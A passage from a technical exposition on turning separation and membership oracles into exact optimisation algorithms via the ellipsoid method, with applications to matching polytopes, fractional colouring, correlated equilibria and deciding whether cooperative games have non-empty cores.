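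If we know a point well inside K, the difficulty disappears. Yudin and Nemirovski proved in 1976 that we can optimise in polynomial time given a membership test, R, r and the centre of an inner ball. The table lists this case alongside the others in the 1988 book, using the book's wording of the weak problems.

| Routine available | What else is known | Optimisation in polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|
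| Separation | R | Yes |
| Separation | An inner ball and its centre, but not R | No |
| Membership | R and an inner ball with its centre | Yes |
| Membership | R and r, but not the centre | No |

Conversely, optimisation yields separation with no extra information. Even R is unnecessary, because the algorithm can find an outer box by maximising and minimising each coordinate.

The proof for membership tests first builds a rough separation routine. With the origin at the known centre, the routine takes a point y outside K and bisects the line from the origin to y to find a point v just outside K. It then tests n points spaced evenly around v, in a plane at right angles to v and slightly nearer to the origin.

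If the test rejects one of these points, that point is closer to the origin than v by a fixed factor, so it replaces v and the step is repeated. All points close enough to the origin are in K, so before long the test accepts all n points. The plane through v at right angles to v then almost separates y from K. If K had a point well beyond this plane and not too far to the side, v would lie between that point and the accepted ones. Then v would be in K by convexity, although the test rejected it.

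The error in the resulting inequality grows with the distance from y, and reducing the rate of growth to β takes time polynomial in 1/β. High accuracy therefore takes too long, but a β of about 1/n is feasible. The shallow-cut ellipsoid method can work with inequalities this rough. Its cuts may miss the centre by up to 1/(n + 1) of the way to the surface. More than half of the ellipsoid then remains, but the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining part is still smaller than the old one. If the cuts missed by 1/n, the volume would stop falling. According to the book, shallow cuts multiply the number of steps by about (n + 1)², or about ten thousand for n = 100.

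Grötschel and colleagues knew of no direct way to get from membership to separation. They had to run the ellipsoid method twice, first to optimise and then, on the polar, to separate, and they suspected that a better understanding would lead to a direct method. *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles* later gave a simple algorithm that minimises a convex function over a convex set with about n² oracle calls and n³ other operations, up to logarithmic factors, and used it to speed up the conversions between the basic problems.

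The theorem on membership tests is of little help in deciding whether a core is empty. It requires a point well inside the core, relative to the plane where the core lies, and any such point is itself a core allocation, so having one already shows that the core is not empty. Once such a point is known, the test is useful for other tasks, for instance finding the core allocation that is best for a particular player.

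### Perfect matchings and odd cuts

A perfect matching is a matching that covers every vertex. To find the heaviest one by linear programming, give each edge e a variable x(e), equal to 1 if the edge is in the matching and 0 if not, and let P be the convex hull of the vectors that perfect matchings produce. Jack Edmonds proved in 1965 that P consists of the vectors x with

- x(e) ≥ 0 for every edge,
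- a total of exactly 1 on the edges at each vertex, and
- a total of at least 1 on every odd cut.

An odd cut is the set of edges that connect a group of an odd number of vertices to the rest of the graph. A perfect matching cannot pair all the vertices in such a group with each other, so at least one edge of the matching leaves the group.

The third condition is necessary. For example, six vertices can be split into two groups of three, with x(e) = ½ on the three edges inside each group and x(e) = 0 on the edges between the groups. Every vertex has a total of 1, so the first two conditions hold. But the cut between the groups has a total of 0, which violates the third condition, so x is not in P.

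A complete graph on 100 vertices has about 3 × 10^29 odd cuts, but separating from P does not require listing them. The first two conditions are quick to check. The third can be checked by treating x(e) as the capacity of edge e and finding an odd cut of smallest total capacity. If the total is below 1, this cut gives the violated inequality, and otherwise x is in P. Manfred Padberg and M. R. Rao had shown how to find such a cut with the standard algorithms for maximum flow. They used a Gomory–Hu tree, whose n − 1 cuts include a smallest cut between every pair of vertices and also a smallest odd cut. The equivalence theorem then gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the heaviest perfect matching.

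Edmonds already had such an algorithm in 1965, and it was faster. The 1981 theorem added a single argument that covered many problems, each of which had needed its own algorithm. It also led to the first polynomial-time algorithms for some problems, such as minimising submodular functions. *Corrigendum to our paper* (1984) corrected one of the 1981 results, on minimising these functions over sets of odd size, but did not change the equivalence theorem.

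The theorem was also useful in the reverse direction, from optimisation to separation. An independent set is a set of vertices no two of which share an edge. George Minty had found a polynomial-time algorithm for the heaviest independent set in claw-free graphs, where no vertex has three neighbours with no edges between them. Nobody knew which inequalities describe the convex hull of these independent sets, but the theorem turned Minty's algorithm into one that finds a violated inequality for any point outside the hull.

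### Hardness passes through as well

If optimisation over a class of sets is NP-hard, separation must be NP-hard too, because a fast separation routine would give a fast optimisation routine. Grötschel and colleagues used this to settle the complexity of fractional colouring. An ordinary colouring divides the vertices of a graph into as few independent sets as possible. A fractional colouring gives independent sets non-negative weights with the smallest possible total, such that the weights of the sets containing any given vertex add up to 1. A ring of five vertices needs three colours, but it has a fractional colouring of total weight 2.5, because each vertex is in two of the ring's five independent sets of size two, and each of these sets can have weight ½.

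By linear programming duality, this total equals the largest sum of vertex values y(v) ≥ 0 such that no independent set has a sum above 1. The vectors y that meet these conditions form the antiblocker of the convex hull of independent sets. The antiblocker is a version of the polar for non-negative vectors, and the equivalence holds for it too. Finding the heaviest independent set is NP-hard, so computing the fractional colouring number with arbitrary vertex weights is also NP-hard.

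Ordinary and fractional colouring can differ in difficulty on the same class of graphs, so the result does more than restate that colouring is hard. In graphs where every vertex has three neighbours, the ordinary colouring number is easy to compute, but the weighted fractional one is NP-hard. In the line graphs of these graphs, the fractional number is easy to compute and the ordinary one is NP-complete.

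For games, the theorem transfers hardness only between separation and optimising arbitrary linear functions. Finding a single core allocation can still be easy when testing membership is hard, as in Benedek and colleagues' game with up to three partnerships per player. For that game, the theorem rules out a fast way to maximise any given linear function over the core, such as the payoff of a chosen group, unless P = NP.

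### Who discovered it

Three groups connected separation with optimisation at nearly the same time. The journal received the paper by Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver on 20 February 1980. That same month, in *On Linear Characterizations of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, Karp and Papadimitriou (1980) proved that no NP-complete optimisation problem has a computationally tractable description by linear inequalities unless NP = coNP. By duality, a few inequalities with suitable multipliers prove that no better solution exists, so if each inequality were easy to verify, every such claim would have a short proof. Using Khachiyan's result, they also gave stronger evidence that these problems have no efficient generator of violated inequalities, and so no fast separation routine.

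Padberg and Rao published their version in 1981. According to Grötschel and colleagues, Padberg and Rao, like Karp and Papadimitriou, assumed somewhat stronger separation routines, which also let them optimise over flat polyhedra. The result for membership tests is older than all of this work, and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare credit Yudin and Nemirovski with first converting a membership test into a separation routine.

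## Getting exact answers from an approximate method

In the matching game on the path a–b–c, player b can form a pair worth 1 with either a or c. Only one pair can form at a time, so v(N) = 1. In the core, a and b must together receive at least 1, which leaves nothing for c. Likewise, b and c must together receive at least 1, which leaves nothing for a. The core is therefore the single point (0, 1, 0), where b receives everything.

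Now let a and c also form a pair, worth a small amount w. By the same double counting as in the earlier three-player game, the players need a total of 1 + w/2 to keep every pair content. They still have only 1, so the core is empty, however small w is. An algorithm that tolerates an error of w accepts (0, 1, 0) both with and without this pair, although the core is empty only with it. Any fixed tolerance is therefore too large when w is small enough.

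Because w is part of the input, the input's length limits how small w can be. For example, a fraction below one billionth has a denominator above a billion, which takes about 30 bits to write. We can therefore use the length to compute an error small enough to settle the question.

### How many digits a corner can need

A polyhedron has facet complexity at most φ if it is the solution set of finitely many inequalities with rational coefficients, where each inequality takes at most φ bits. It has vertex complexity at most ν if it is the convex hull of finitely many rational points of at most ν bits each. (An unbounded polyhedron also needs directions of at most ν bits each.) Grötschel and colleagues call a polyhedron well-described when it is given with the dimension n of the surrounding space and a bound φ on its facet complexity.

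The number of inequalities does not affect φ, which helps because the core has exponentially many. In x(S) ≥ v(S), every coefficient is 0 or 1 and takes at most 2 bits. In a matching game with 100 players and weights up to one million, no coalition is worth more than 50 million, which takes 27 bits. So φ = 100 × 2 + 27 = 227 is enough for all 10^30 inequalities.

Section 6.2 of the 1988 book shows that each kind of complexity limits the other:

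- facet complexity φ implies vertex complexity at most 4n²φ, and
- vertex complexity ν implies facet complexity at most 3n²ν.

The first bound follows from Cramer's rule. A corner solves n of the inequalities taken as equations, so each of its coordinates is a quotient of two determinants whose entries come from those inequalities. Each determinant takes at most 2nφ bits, so a coordinate takes at most 4nφ bits and the whole corner at most 4n²φ. The second bound follows similarly, because n corners fix the plane through a facet and its coefficients are again determinants.

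For the 100-player game, the first bound is about 9 million bits. Grötschel and colleagues wanted only a polynomial bound, and they note that one could improve their estimates considerably. For a core, the determinants in the denominators come from matrices of zeros and ones. Such a determinant of order 100 is at most about 10^71, so no corner has a denominator of more than 72 digits.

These bounds also give the two radii that the ellipsoid method needs. All corners lie within 2^ν of the origin, and a polyhedron with positive volume contains a ball of radius 2^(−7n³φ). In the example, that exponent is about −1.6 billion, and the limit on the number of steps exceeds 20 trillion.

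Bounding the size of the numbers also means that a point cannot violate an inequality by an arbitrarily small amount. If all payoffs and values are in whole cents, a coalition that receives less than its value is short by at least one cent. More generally, suppose the coordinates of a point y have the common denominator q. If y violates an inequality a·x ≤ b of at most φ bits, then a·y exceeds b by at least 1/(q · 2^φ). So if y is within 2^(−2φ)/q of the polyhedron, it lies in the polyhedron. Finding a nearby point with a small denominator is therefore enough to turn an approximate answer into an exact one.

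### Rounding to a corner

Continued fractions can recover an exact fraction from an approximation of a single number. For example, the inverse of 0.667 is about 1.499, which has whole part 1 and remainder 0.499. The inverse of that remainder is about 2.003, which has whole part 2 and remainder 0.003, and the inverse of that is 333. Stopping before the 333 gives 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. Two different fractions with denominators up to T differ by at least 1/T², so at most one such fraction is closer than 1/(2T²) to a given number. If there is one, the method finds it quickly.

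Rounding each coordinate in this way works if the approximate answer is close to an optimal corner, but it may not be close to any corner. In the four-player game of the earlier sections, with x₂ and x₃ as coordinates, the core is a triangle with corners (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3). Every point on the side from (3, 1) to (3, 3) is best for player 2, so an approximate answer may be near the middle of that side, where rounding may not give a corner. Rounding can also give the wrong corner if the approximate answer is close to one that is only almost optimal.

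Theorem 3.8 of the 1981 paper by Grötschel and colleagues removes both problems by changing the objective slightly. Let T be a limit on the numerators and denominators in the corners and in one known interior point. For an objective c with integer coefficients, set Q = 2T^(2n+1) and maximise d·x instead of c·x, where

d = Qⁿc + (1, Q, Q², …, Qⁿ⁻¹).

The difference between two corners has the form z/α, where α is a positive integer of at most T^(2n) and z is an integer vector with entries smaller than Q in size. So the comparison between the corners depends on the sign of

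d·z = Qⁿ(c·z) + z₁ + Qz₂ + … + Qⁿ⁻¹zₙ.

The terms after the first add up to less than Qⁿ in size. Since c·z is an integer, they cannot outweigh the first term unless c·z is 0, so the best corner for d is also a best corner for c. If c·z is 0, the remaining terms break the tie. They cannot cancel, because the entries of z behave like digits in base Q. The best corner for d is therefore unique, and it beats every other corner by at least T^(−2n).

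The next step is to solve the weak optimisation problem for d with error ε = 1/(10‖d‖√n · T^(2n+3)). The answer is close to some mixture of corners, and a mixture with much weight on the inferior corners would miss the optimum by more than the allowed error. So the answer is within 1/(2T²) of the best corner, and continued fractions recover each of that corner's coordinates. The numbers are huge, but they have only polynomially many digits.

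In the triangle, T = 5 is enough, with (5/2, 5/2) as the interior point. Then Q = 6,250 and d = (39,062,501, 6,250). Player 3's payoff counts about 1/6,250 as much as player 2's, which is enough to make (3, 3) score higher than (3, 1). With an error of about 2 × 10^−14, the weak answer is within 0.02 of (3, 3), so its coordinates, which might be 2.99 and 3.01, round to 3.

### Cores with no volume

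Theorem 3.8 requires a polytope with volume, but a core has none because it lies in the plane x(N) = v(N). Substituting for one player's payoff removes this equation, but the core may satisfy others. In the four-player game, x₁ + x₂ = 3 holds throughout the core, although the list contains only x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3. On the path a–b–c, after substituting x_c = 1 − x_a − x_b, the core is the single point (x_a, x_b) = (0, 1), which still has no area.

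The table shows the ellipsoid method on the path, starting from a disc of radius 1 around the equal split in that plane. The routine returns a coalition with the largest excess.

| Payoffs of a, b and c at the centre | Coalition returned | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | {a,b} | 0.33 |
| 0.57, 0.57, −0.14 | {b,c} | 0.57 |
| 0.25, 0.73, 0.02 | {b,c} | 0.25 |
| 0.05, 0.83, 0.12 | {a,b} | 0.12 |

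The centres move towards (0, 1, 0), but one would land exactly on it only by chance. After 100 steps, the ellipse has about four trillionths of its original area. A run on an empty core would also end with a tiny ellipse, so the area alone is not enough to tell whether the core is empty.

For a linear program whose inequalities are listed explicitly, Khachiyan loosened each one by a tiny amount, which gives a non-empty feasible set volume but leaves an empty one empty. This is harder with a separation routine, which may return an inequality that the point violates only slightly even when it violates another by a lot. The 1988 book reports no elementary trick for this case and uses the shape of the ellipsoids instead.

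If a set has no volume, the ellipsoids around it become thin in some direction. The plane through the centre perpendicular to the shortest axis then almost contains the set. If we can round this plane to one that contains the set exactly, we can eliminate a variable and continue with one fewer dimension.

On the path, crude rounding is enough. The ellipse around the fourth centre is 2.7 times as long as it is wide, and its long axis lies on the line x_a + 0.08x_b = 0.11. Rounding the coefficients to integers gives x_a = 0, which does hold on the core. The remaining search for x_b shrinks to 1. That leaves only (0, 1, 0), and the routine accepts it. (The proof demands far thinner ellipses before it guarantees that the rounding is right.)

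In higher dimensions, rounding the coefficients one at a time may fail because each can get a different denominator, and clearing all the denominators magnifies the errors. Simultaneous Diophantine approximation finds a single denominator for all the numbers. Given α₁, …, αₙ and an error ε, the goal is to find integers p₁, …, pₙ and q > 0 such that every |qαᵢ − pᵢ| is at most ε. For 0.333 and 0.249, for example, q = 12 gives 3.996 and 2.988, so 4/12 and 3/12 are good approximations.

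Dirichlet proved that some q of at most ε^(−n) always works, but his proof gives no fast way to find it. Grötschel and colleagues explained in 1984 that an algorithm by Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász finds a q of at most 2^(n²) · ε^(−n) in polynomial time. The algorithm looks for short vectors in a lattice, which is the set of all integer combinations of some given vectors.

Section 6.4 of the 1988 book uses this tool as follows to find a point of a bounded polyhedron P or show that P is empty. Let ν = 4n²φ.

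1. Run the ellipsoid method until it finds a point of P or a very thin ellipsoid. In the second case, compute a vector u with largest coefficient 1 and a number β such that u·x is within 2^(−10nν) of β for every x in P.
2. Approximate the coefficients of u and the number β with a common denominator q of at most 2^(7nν). This gives an integer vector p and an integer d, with errors of at most 2^(−4ν).
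3. At every corner x of P, the number p·x − d is now smaller than 2^(−ν) in size. But x takes at most ν bits, so p·x − d is a fraction with a denominator of at most 2^ν. It must be 0, and P lies in the plane p·x = d.
4. Use this equation to eliminate a variable and start again.

After at most n rounds, the method has either found a point of P or narrowed the search to one candidate, which the separation routine accepts or rejects. If P is empty, the procedure still produces equations, since every plane contains the empty set, but the routine rejects the last candidate. This happens when a and c can form a pair worth w. If the polyhedron is unbounded, the procedure first intersects it with a cube large enough to contain all its corners.

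### The exact equivalence

The result is a strong version of the equivalence between separation and optimisation. For well-described polyhedra, an exact routine for either problem gives an exact algorithm for the other in oracle-polynomial time. The polyhedron may be flat, unbounded or empty, and the algorithm doesn't need a ball inside it as input. The optimisation algorithm returns a best point, reports that the polyhedron is empty, or returns a direction in which the objective grows without limit.

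With an exact test for emptiness, a separation oracle for P gives an optimisation algorithm in a few steps. To maximise a bounded objective c·x, the algorithm bisects on a target γ, testing each time whether P contains a point with c·x ≥ γ. When the interval is small enough, continued fractions give the exact maximum, and one more run finds a point that attains it. Going from optimisation to separation again uses polarity.

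For a core, φ follows from a bound on the largest v(S), so the theorem requires only a fast, exact search for a violated coalition. A membership test is still not enough, because almost every point lies outside a flat set. On the path, the test would reject every point except one.

In 1982, Edmonds, Lovász and Pulleyblank published a method that uses an optimisation routine to find the hidden equations without Diophantine approximation. Each round takes a linear function that is constant on the points of P found so far but is not a combination of the equations found so far, then maximises and minimises it over P. If the two values agree, the function gives a new equation. In the four-player game, for instance, the largest and smallest values of x₁ + x₂ over the core are both 3, which gives the equation x₁ + x₂ = 3. If the values differ, one of the two optimal points lies outside the flat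 space through the earlier points. The method starts from one corner of P and finds every equation in n rounds.

### Mixtures of corners and dual solutions

An exact optimisation routine can also show why a point belongs to a polytope. By Theorem 3.9 of the 1981 paper, it can be used to write any rational point y of the polytope as a mixture of at most n + 1 corners. The method starts at any corner and follows the line through y until it leaves the polytope. The exit point lies on a facet, which has one dimension less. The method then chooses a corner of that facet and repeats with the exit point in place of y.

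The line from (3, 3) through the point (2.5, 2.5) leaves the triangle at (2, 2), halfway between the corners (1, 3) and (3, 1). Since (2.5, 2.5) is halfway between (3, 3) and (2, 2), it equals one half of (3, 3) plus one quarter of each of the other two corners.

Theorem 3.10 applies the same construction to the polar, whose corners correspond to facets of the original polytope. This gives an optimal dual solution that uses at most n inequalities, all of them facet-defining.

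The 1988 book also shows how to obtain a dual solution from the cuts. One runs the ellipsoid method, collects every inequality that the separation routine returns, tightens each one until it touches the polyhedron, and discards all other inequalities. The optimum does not change, because a run on the smaller system could receive the same answers and would then have to end with the same value. The smaller system has only polynomially many inequalities, so one can write down its dual and solve it as an ordinary linear program.

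This avoids the problem that the dual for a core has one variable for each coalition, because all but polynomially many of those variables can be 0. In the game where a and c can form a pair worth w, for example, only the three pairs need a nonzero weight, and each gets ½.

The argument requires a limit, fixed in advance, on the length of the inequalities the routine returns. Without this limit, the routine can return cuts tilted slightly differently each time and never return a facet. A routine that returns violated coalitions meets the condition automatically.

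### When the cuts need too many digits

A well-known algorithm for another kind of game failed because of this condition. In a correlated equilibrium, an intermediary draws a combination of actions, one for each player, from a known probability distribution and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains by deviating. The equilibrium constraints are linear, but each combination of actions has its own probability, so the number of variables is exponential in the number of players.

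In 2008, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proposed a polynomial-time algorithm called "Ellipsoid Against Hope". It runs the ellipsoid method on a dual program that has few variables, and that has no solution because an equilibrium always exists. They argued that the cuts from this run form a small system that also has no solution, so solving the dual of that system gives an equilibrium.

Each cut, however, combined the program's original constraints and could take more bits to write than any of them. The method's stopping volume was small enough for the original constraints but could be too large for the cuts, which might still have a solution in the tiny region that remained. Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar pointed this out in 2010 with a symmetric game in which three players have two actions each. The game's only equilibrium of the form the algorithm produces has irrational probabilities, so the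 algorithm could not return it exactly.

Jiang and Leyton-Brown's *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* repairs the algorithm by changing the separation routine. The old routine chose each player's action independently at random so that the constraints were violated on average over all combinations of actions. At least one combination must therefore violate its own constraint. The new routine finds one by fixing the players' actions one at a time, always choosing an action that keeps the average over the remaining combinations on the violating side. The cut is now one of the original constraints, so the original limit on bits applies.

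They tightened the constraints slightly because a small final volume shows only that the system of cuts is empty or flat. If the tightened system had a solution, a small cube around it would satisfy the original constraints, so the original system would have volume. The tightened system is therefore empty, and its dual gives an exact equilibrium. For 100 players with two actions each, the equilibrium uses at most 201 of the 2^100 combinations.

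### A route without Diophantine rounding

*On finding exact solutions of linear programs in the oracle model* replaces the limit on bits with a geometric measure, δ. The coefficients and right-hand side of each inequality form a vector. δ is the largest number such that, in every linearly independent set of these vectors, the sine of the angle between each vector and the span of the others is at least δ. A small δ means that some independent inequalities are almost dependent.

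The algorithm uses an approximate solver to find either a feasible point or a weighted combination of returned inequalities that nearly cancels. Independent vectors cannot cancel more closely than a limit set by δ, so a closer cancellation proves that the vectors are dependent. The algorithm can then turn some of the inequalities into equations and continue in fewer dimensions. On the path, the inequality of {b,c} amounts to x_a ≤ 0, which cancels exactly with x_a ≥ 0. Together they give x_a = 0 without rounding an ellipse's axis.

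The algorithm makes on the order of n² log(n/δ) calls to the separation routine. If all coefficients and right-hand sides are integers of size at most B, the bound becomes n³ log(nB). The algorithm doesn't need to know δ in advance, because it starts with the guess 1/n and lowers it whenever it finds evidence that the guess was too high. It also produces dual solutions along the way, whereas the 1988 method has to solve a second, much larger linear program to get them. But it requires the separation routine to take its inequalities from a fixed finite list, as a search for violated coalitions does.

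*Minimizing Convex Functions with Rational Minimizers* (2020) uses the lattice methods more directly than the 1988 book and so needs fewer calls. It also shows that bounded numbers alone do not guarantee a small number of calls. If a convex function has an integer minimiser but some corners of its set of minimisers are not integers, finding an integer one can take exponentially many calls.

*On finding exact solutions of linear programs in the oracle model* proves that no deterministic algorithm can optimise exactly over every polyhedron with a number of separation oracle calls that depends only on n, even if the polyhedron is full-dimensional and the oracle always returns a facet. A bound for such an algorithm must therefore also depend on some measure of the numbers that describe the polyhedron.

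## Testing core membership and core non-emptiness with a separation routine

For a game, a separation routine searches for a coalition whose core constraint is violated. If v(N) is known, a fast routine is enough to answer all three core questions. The simplest case is a routine that takes any payoff vector x as input, whatever its entries add up to.

The separation routine has to exploit the structure of the game. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* notes that no generic polynomial-time routine solves the separation problem exactly, and some of its own routines use a language model to name an underpaid coalition S. Anyone can check whether S is underpaid by computing v(S). A report that no coalition is underpaid is much harder to check, and the method relies on that report whenever it accepts an allocation.

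### Testing membership

To test whether x is in the core:

1. Add up the payoffs. If x(N) is not v(N), answer "no". The separating inequality is x(N) ≥ v(N) if the total is too low and x(N) ≤ v(N) if it is too high.
2. Find the coalition S with the largest excess v(S) − x(S). If the excess is positive, answer "no" and return the inequality of S, which every core allocation satisfies and x violates.
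3. Otherwise, answer "yes".

When the payoffs in x sum to v(N), the largest excess cannot be negative, because the empty coalition and N both have excess 0. So x is in the core exactly when the largest excess is 0. Step 2 needs only one violated coalition, but combinatorial algorithms often find one with the largest excess anyway. The violated coalition's inequality has no error term, so the strong version of the equivalence theorem applies. *Flow Games with Public Arcs* (2026) uses violated coalitions this way, together with a bound on facet complexity.

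A core membership test often has to check only a few kinds of coalition. In the games of *The Core and the Nucleolus of S-T Transversal Games* (2026), certain sets of players are called connectors, and a coalition's value is the largest number of disjoint connectors it contains. If no payoff is negative and a coalition worth j receives less than j, then at least one of its j disjoint connectors receives less than 1. So once the test has confirmed that the payoffs are nonnegative and sum to the grand coalition's value, it only has to look for a minimal connector that receives less than 1.

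### The smallest total that satisfies every coalition

Running the ellipsoid method on the core itself is awkward, because the core is flat and may be empty. It is easier to drop the condition x(N) = v(N) and ask how much money it would take to satisfy every smaller coalition:

minimise x(N) subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S other than the empty one and N.

Let P be the polyhedron that these inequalities define, and let m be the minimum total payoff over P. The core is non-empty exactly when m ≤ v(N). If the core is non-empty, any core allocation lies in P and has total v(N), so m ≤ v(N). Conversely, if m ≤ v(N), we can take a payoff vector in P with total m and give the surplus v(N) − m to any player. No player's payoff falls, so every inequality still holds, and the total is now v(N), so the result is a core allocation.

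Unlike the core, P contains an obvious ball. Let V be at least |v(S)| for every coalition S, and consider the ball of radius 1 around the point (V + 1, …, V + 1). At every point in this ball, each player gets at least V, so each non-empty coalition does too, and the ball therefore lies in P. In a matching game, V can be the sum of all the edge weights. A crude overestimate adds few steps, because the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of V.

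P is unbounded, since we can always raise every player's payoff, but its minimisers lie in a bounded region. Each single player is a coalition, so x_i ≥ −V throughout P. Giving every player V satisfies all the inequalities, so m ≤ nV. At a minimiser, the total is therefore at most nV and the other n − 1 players get at least −V each, so no player gets more than (2n − 1)V. We can therefore add the conditions x_i ≤ 2n(V + 1) without losing a minimiser or any part of the ball. The remaining polytope lies within distance R = 2n√n(V + 1) of the ball's centre.

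### How much accuracy the decision needs

Suppose all values are integers. (If they are fractions, multiply them by a common denominator.) P has a corner at which the total is smallest, and this corner solves n of the coalition inequalities taken as equations. Their coefficients are zeros and ones, so by Cramer's rule the denominator of m is at most the largest determinant of a zero-one matrix of order n. Hadamard's inequality bounds that determinant by

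D = (n + 1)^((n+1)/2) / 2ⁿ.

If m is greater than the integer v(N), the difference is at least 1/D. So we run the ellipsoid method with objective cuts and an error ε smaller than 1/D, and look at the total z(N) of the best point z it finds. If z(N) < v(N) + 1/D, then m ≤ v(N) and the core is non-empty. Otherwise, m ≥ v(N) + 1/D − ε > v(N) and the core is empty.

For the earlier matching game with 100 players and weights of up to a million, V is 50 million, R is about 10^11 and D is about 10^71. With ε = 10^−72, the bound from the section on the ellipsoid method gives about 4.4 million steps. The general bound for a polyhedron of this facet complexity was over 20 trillion steps, mainly because it allows for a far smaller inner ball. Even 4.4 million steps is impractical, because each step must find a violated coalition and compute with many digits.

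The conclusion holds for any class of games that meets three conditions:

- v(N) and a bound V are computable in polynomial time,
- the values are rational numbers with polynomially many digits, and
- a polynomial-time routine finds a violated coalition other than N for every rational vector x, or correctly reports that there is none.

For such a class, polynomial-time algorithms can test core membership, decide whether the core is empty, find a core allocation if one exists, and maximise any linear function over the core. When the core is empty, they also produce a short proof that it is.

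### From the minimiser to a core allocation

An approximate minimiser is enough to decide whether the core is empty, but it may not give a core allocation. If the ellipsoid method finds a point of P whose total is at most v(N), it can stop and divide the difference among the players to get a core allocation. If m = v(N), it can find such a point only by luck, because nearly all points of P then have totals above v(N).

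Often there is no surplus. Whenever N can earn v(N) by splitting into two separate coalitions S and T, so that v(N) = v(S) + v(T), every point of P has a total of at least v(N). In the four-player matching game, for example, the two outer pairs earn 3 each, so m = v(N) = 6. In such cases the algorithm has to find an exact minimiser. Because P with the upper limits is a bounded polytope with a known interior point, Theorem 3.8 of the 1981 paper by Grötschel and colleagues applies and gives an exact corner without a search for hidden equations.

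### Choosing among core allocations

A player's payoff can vary widely within the core. In the four-player game, player 2 can get anything from 1 to 3. Dimitrov and Plaxton (2008), in *Buyer-Supplier Games*, call the difference between a player's best and worst core payoffs the focus point price, because it is the most the player can lose from the group's choice of core allocation. Computing it for player i requires maximising and minimising x_i over the core.

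The membership procedure above is an exact separation routine for the core, so by the strong equivalence theorem we can maximise any linear function w·x over the core, even though the core is not full-dimensional. Because we know m, we can also use a simpler method.

Suppose first that m < v(N). Take the line segment from a minimiser to the centre of the ball in P. Somewhere on it is a point with total exactly v(N). Since P is convex, it contains a ball around this point too, scaled down in proportion to the distance from the minimiser. Its radius is

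(v(N) − m) / (n(V + 1) − m).

The part of this ball in the plane x(N) = v(N) lies in the core, so the core has dimension n − 1. Once we use this equation to eliminate one payoff, the ordinary ellipsoid method can optimise over the core.

If m = v(N), the core may have a lower dimension, but it is exactly the set of minimisers. Grötschel and colleagues describe in the 1988 book how to optimise a second function over the optimal points of a first one by adding a small multiple of the second to the first. Here we maximise w·x − M · x(N) over P, with M large enough that no gain in w·x outweighs the penalty for increasing the total. M needs only polynomially many digits. In the four-player game, any M > 1 is enough to find the best core payoff for player 2. Raising x₂ above 3 adds at least as much to the total as to x₂, so the maximum is at x₂ = 3.

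### Balanced weights and the Bondareva–Shapley theorem

Linear programming duality gives a second description of m. The dual has a variable y(S) for each coalition S other than the empty one and N. It asks for the largest value of

Σ y(S)v(S)

subject to y(S) ≥ 0 and the condition that, for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. These are the balanced weights that appeared in the first section. (The weights have to add up to exactly 1 rather than at most 1 because the program does not require payoffs to be non-negative.) Both programs have feasible solutions, so their optimal values are equal, and m is the largest total value that balanced weights can reach.

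Since the core is non-empty exactly when m ≤ v(N), it is non-empty exactly when Σ y(S)v(S) ≤ v(N) for all balanced weights. Olga Bondareva published this theorem in 1963, and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, arrived at it independently. Half of it needs no duality. If x is in the core, then

Σ y(S)v(S) ≤ Σ y(S)x(S) = x(N) = v(N).

The first equality holds because the weights on each payoff x_i on its left-hand side add up to 1. Conversely, by duality, a core allocation exists if no balanced weights give a weighted sum of coalition values greater than v(N).

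One can read the weights as a timetable in which each player has one unit of time and each coalition S works together for a fraction y(S) of it, producing y(S)v(S). The core is empty exactly when some timetable produces more than all the players do by working together full-time.

Using the theorem directly to test for a core seems no easier than using the original definition, since there are infinitely many balanced weights and each assigns a number to about 2ⁿ coalitions. Greco and colleagues discuss this problem when they look for a short certificate that a core is empty, because the obvious certificate from the theorem is exponentially long. But the dual has only n equations, one for each player. By a standard fact about linear programs, it therefore has an optimal solution with at most n positive weights. If a 100-player game has an empty core, at most 100 of its roughly 10^30 coalitions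 are enough to prove it.

The ellipsoid method also finds such a proof. The polynomially many coalitions that the routine returns during the minimisation are enough to construct an optimal dual solution, as we explained in the previous section. The upper limits we added earlier on the payoffs have zero weight in this solution, because every minimiser is strictly below them.

To verify that a core is empty, one only has to compute v(N) and the values of at most n coalitions and check the weights by simple arithmetic, whereas verifying that an allocation is in the core generally requires running the separation routine again. If v(S) is easy to compute, every empty core has a short proof of emptiness, even in games with no fast separation routine, although finding the proof can be hard. Deciding non-emptiness is therefore in coNP for all games in which v(S) is easy to compute.

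### The triangle game

In the three-player matching game from the first section, each pair is worth 1 and v(N) is also 1. The equal split of ⅓ each has the right total but fails the membership test, because each pair gets ⅔ and so has excess ⅓. *Computing the Nucleolus of Weighted Cooperative Matching Games in Polynomial Time* (2018) explains that, for a matching game with non-negative payoffs, finding the largest excess amounts to finding a heaviest matching when each edge uv has weight w(uv) − x(u) − x(v). At the equal split, every edge has weight ⅓, so any single edge is a heaviest matching.

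Failing at the equal split does not show that the core is empty, so we minimise x₁ + x₂ + x₃ subject to

- x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1, and
- x₁, x₂, x₃ ≥ 0.

Here V = 1, so P contains the ball of radius 1 around (2, 2, 2). The formula for D gives 4²/2³ = 2, so m is a multiple of ½. The ellipsoid method needs an error just below ½ to decide the question, and it then takes at most 193 steps.

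We can find the minimum by hand with one feasible point for each program. Giving each player ½ satisfies all six inequalities, for a total of 3/2. The balanced weights from the first section, ½ on each pair, also give 3/2. Since the two values are equal, both solutions are optimal. The minimum of 3/2 is more than v(N), so the three weights prove that the core is empty.

The players in the triangle game are ½ short of the total they need for a non-empty core. In *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) study this shortfall, the smallest outside payment to the whole group that would make the core non-empty. They compute it with the same linear program, but also require non-negative payoffs and a total of at least v(N). In their voting game, any q of the n equal voters can win a prize of 1, and the cost of stability is n/q − 1. With n = 3 and q = 2,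 the coalition values are the same as in the triangle game, and the cost of stability is ½.

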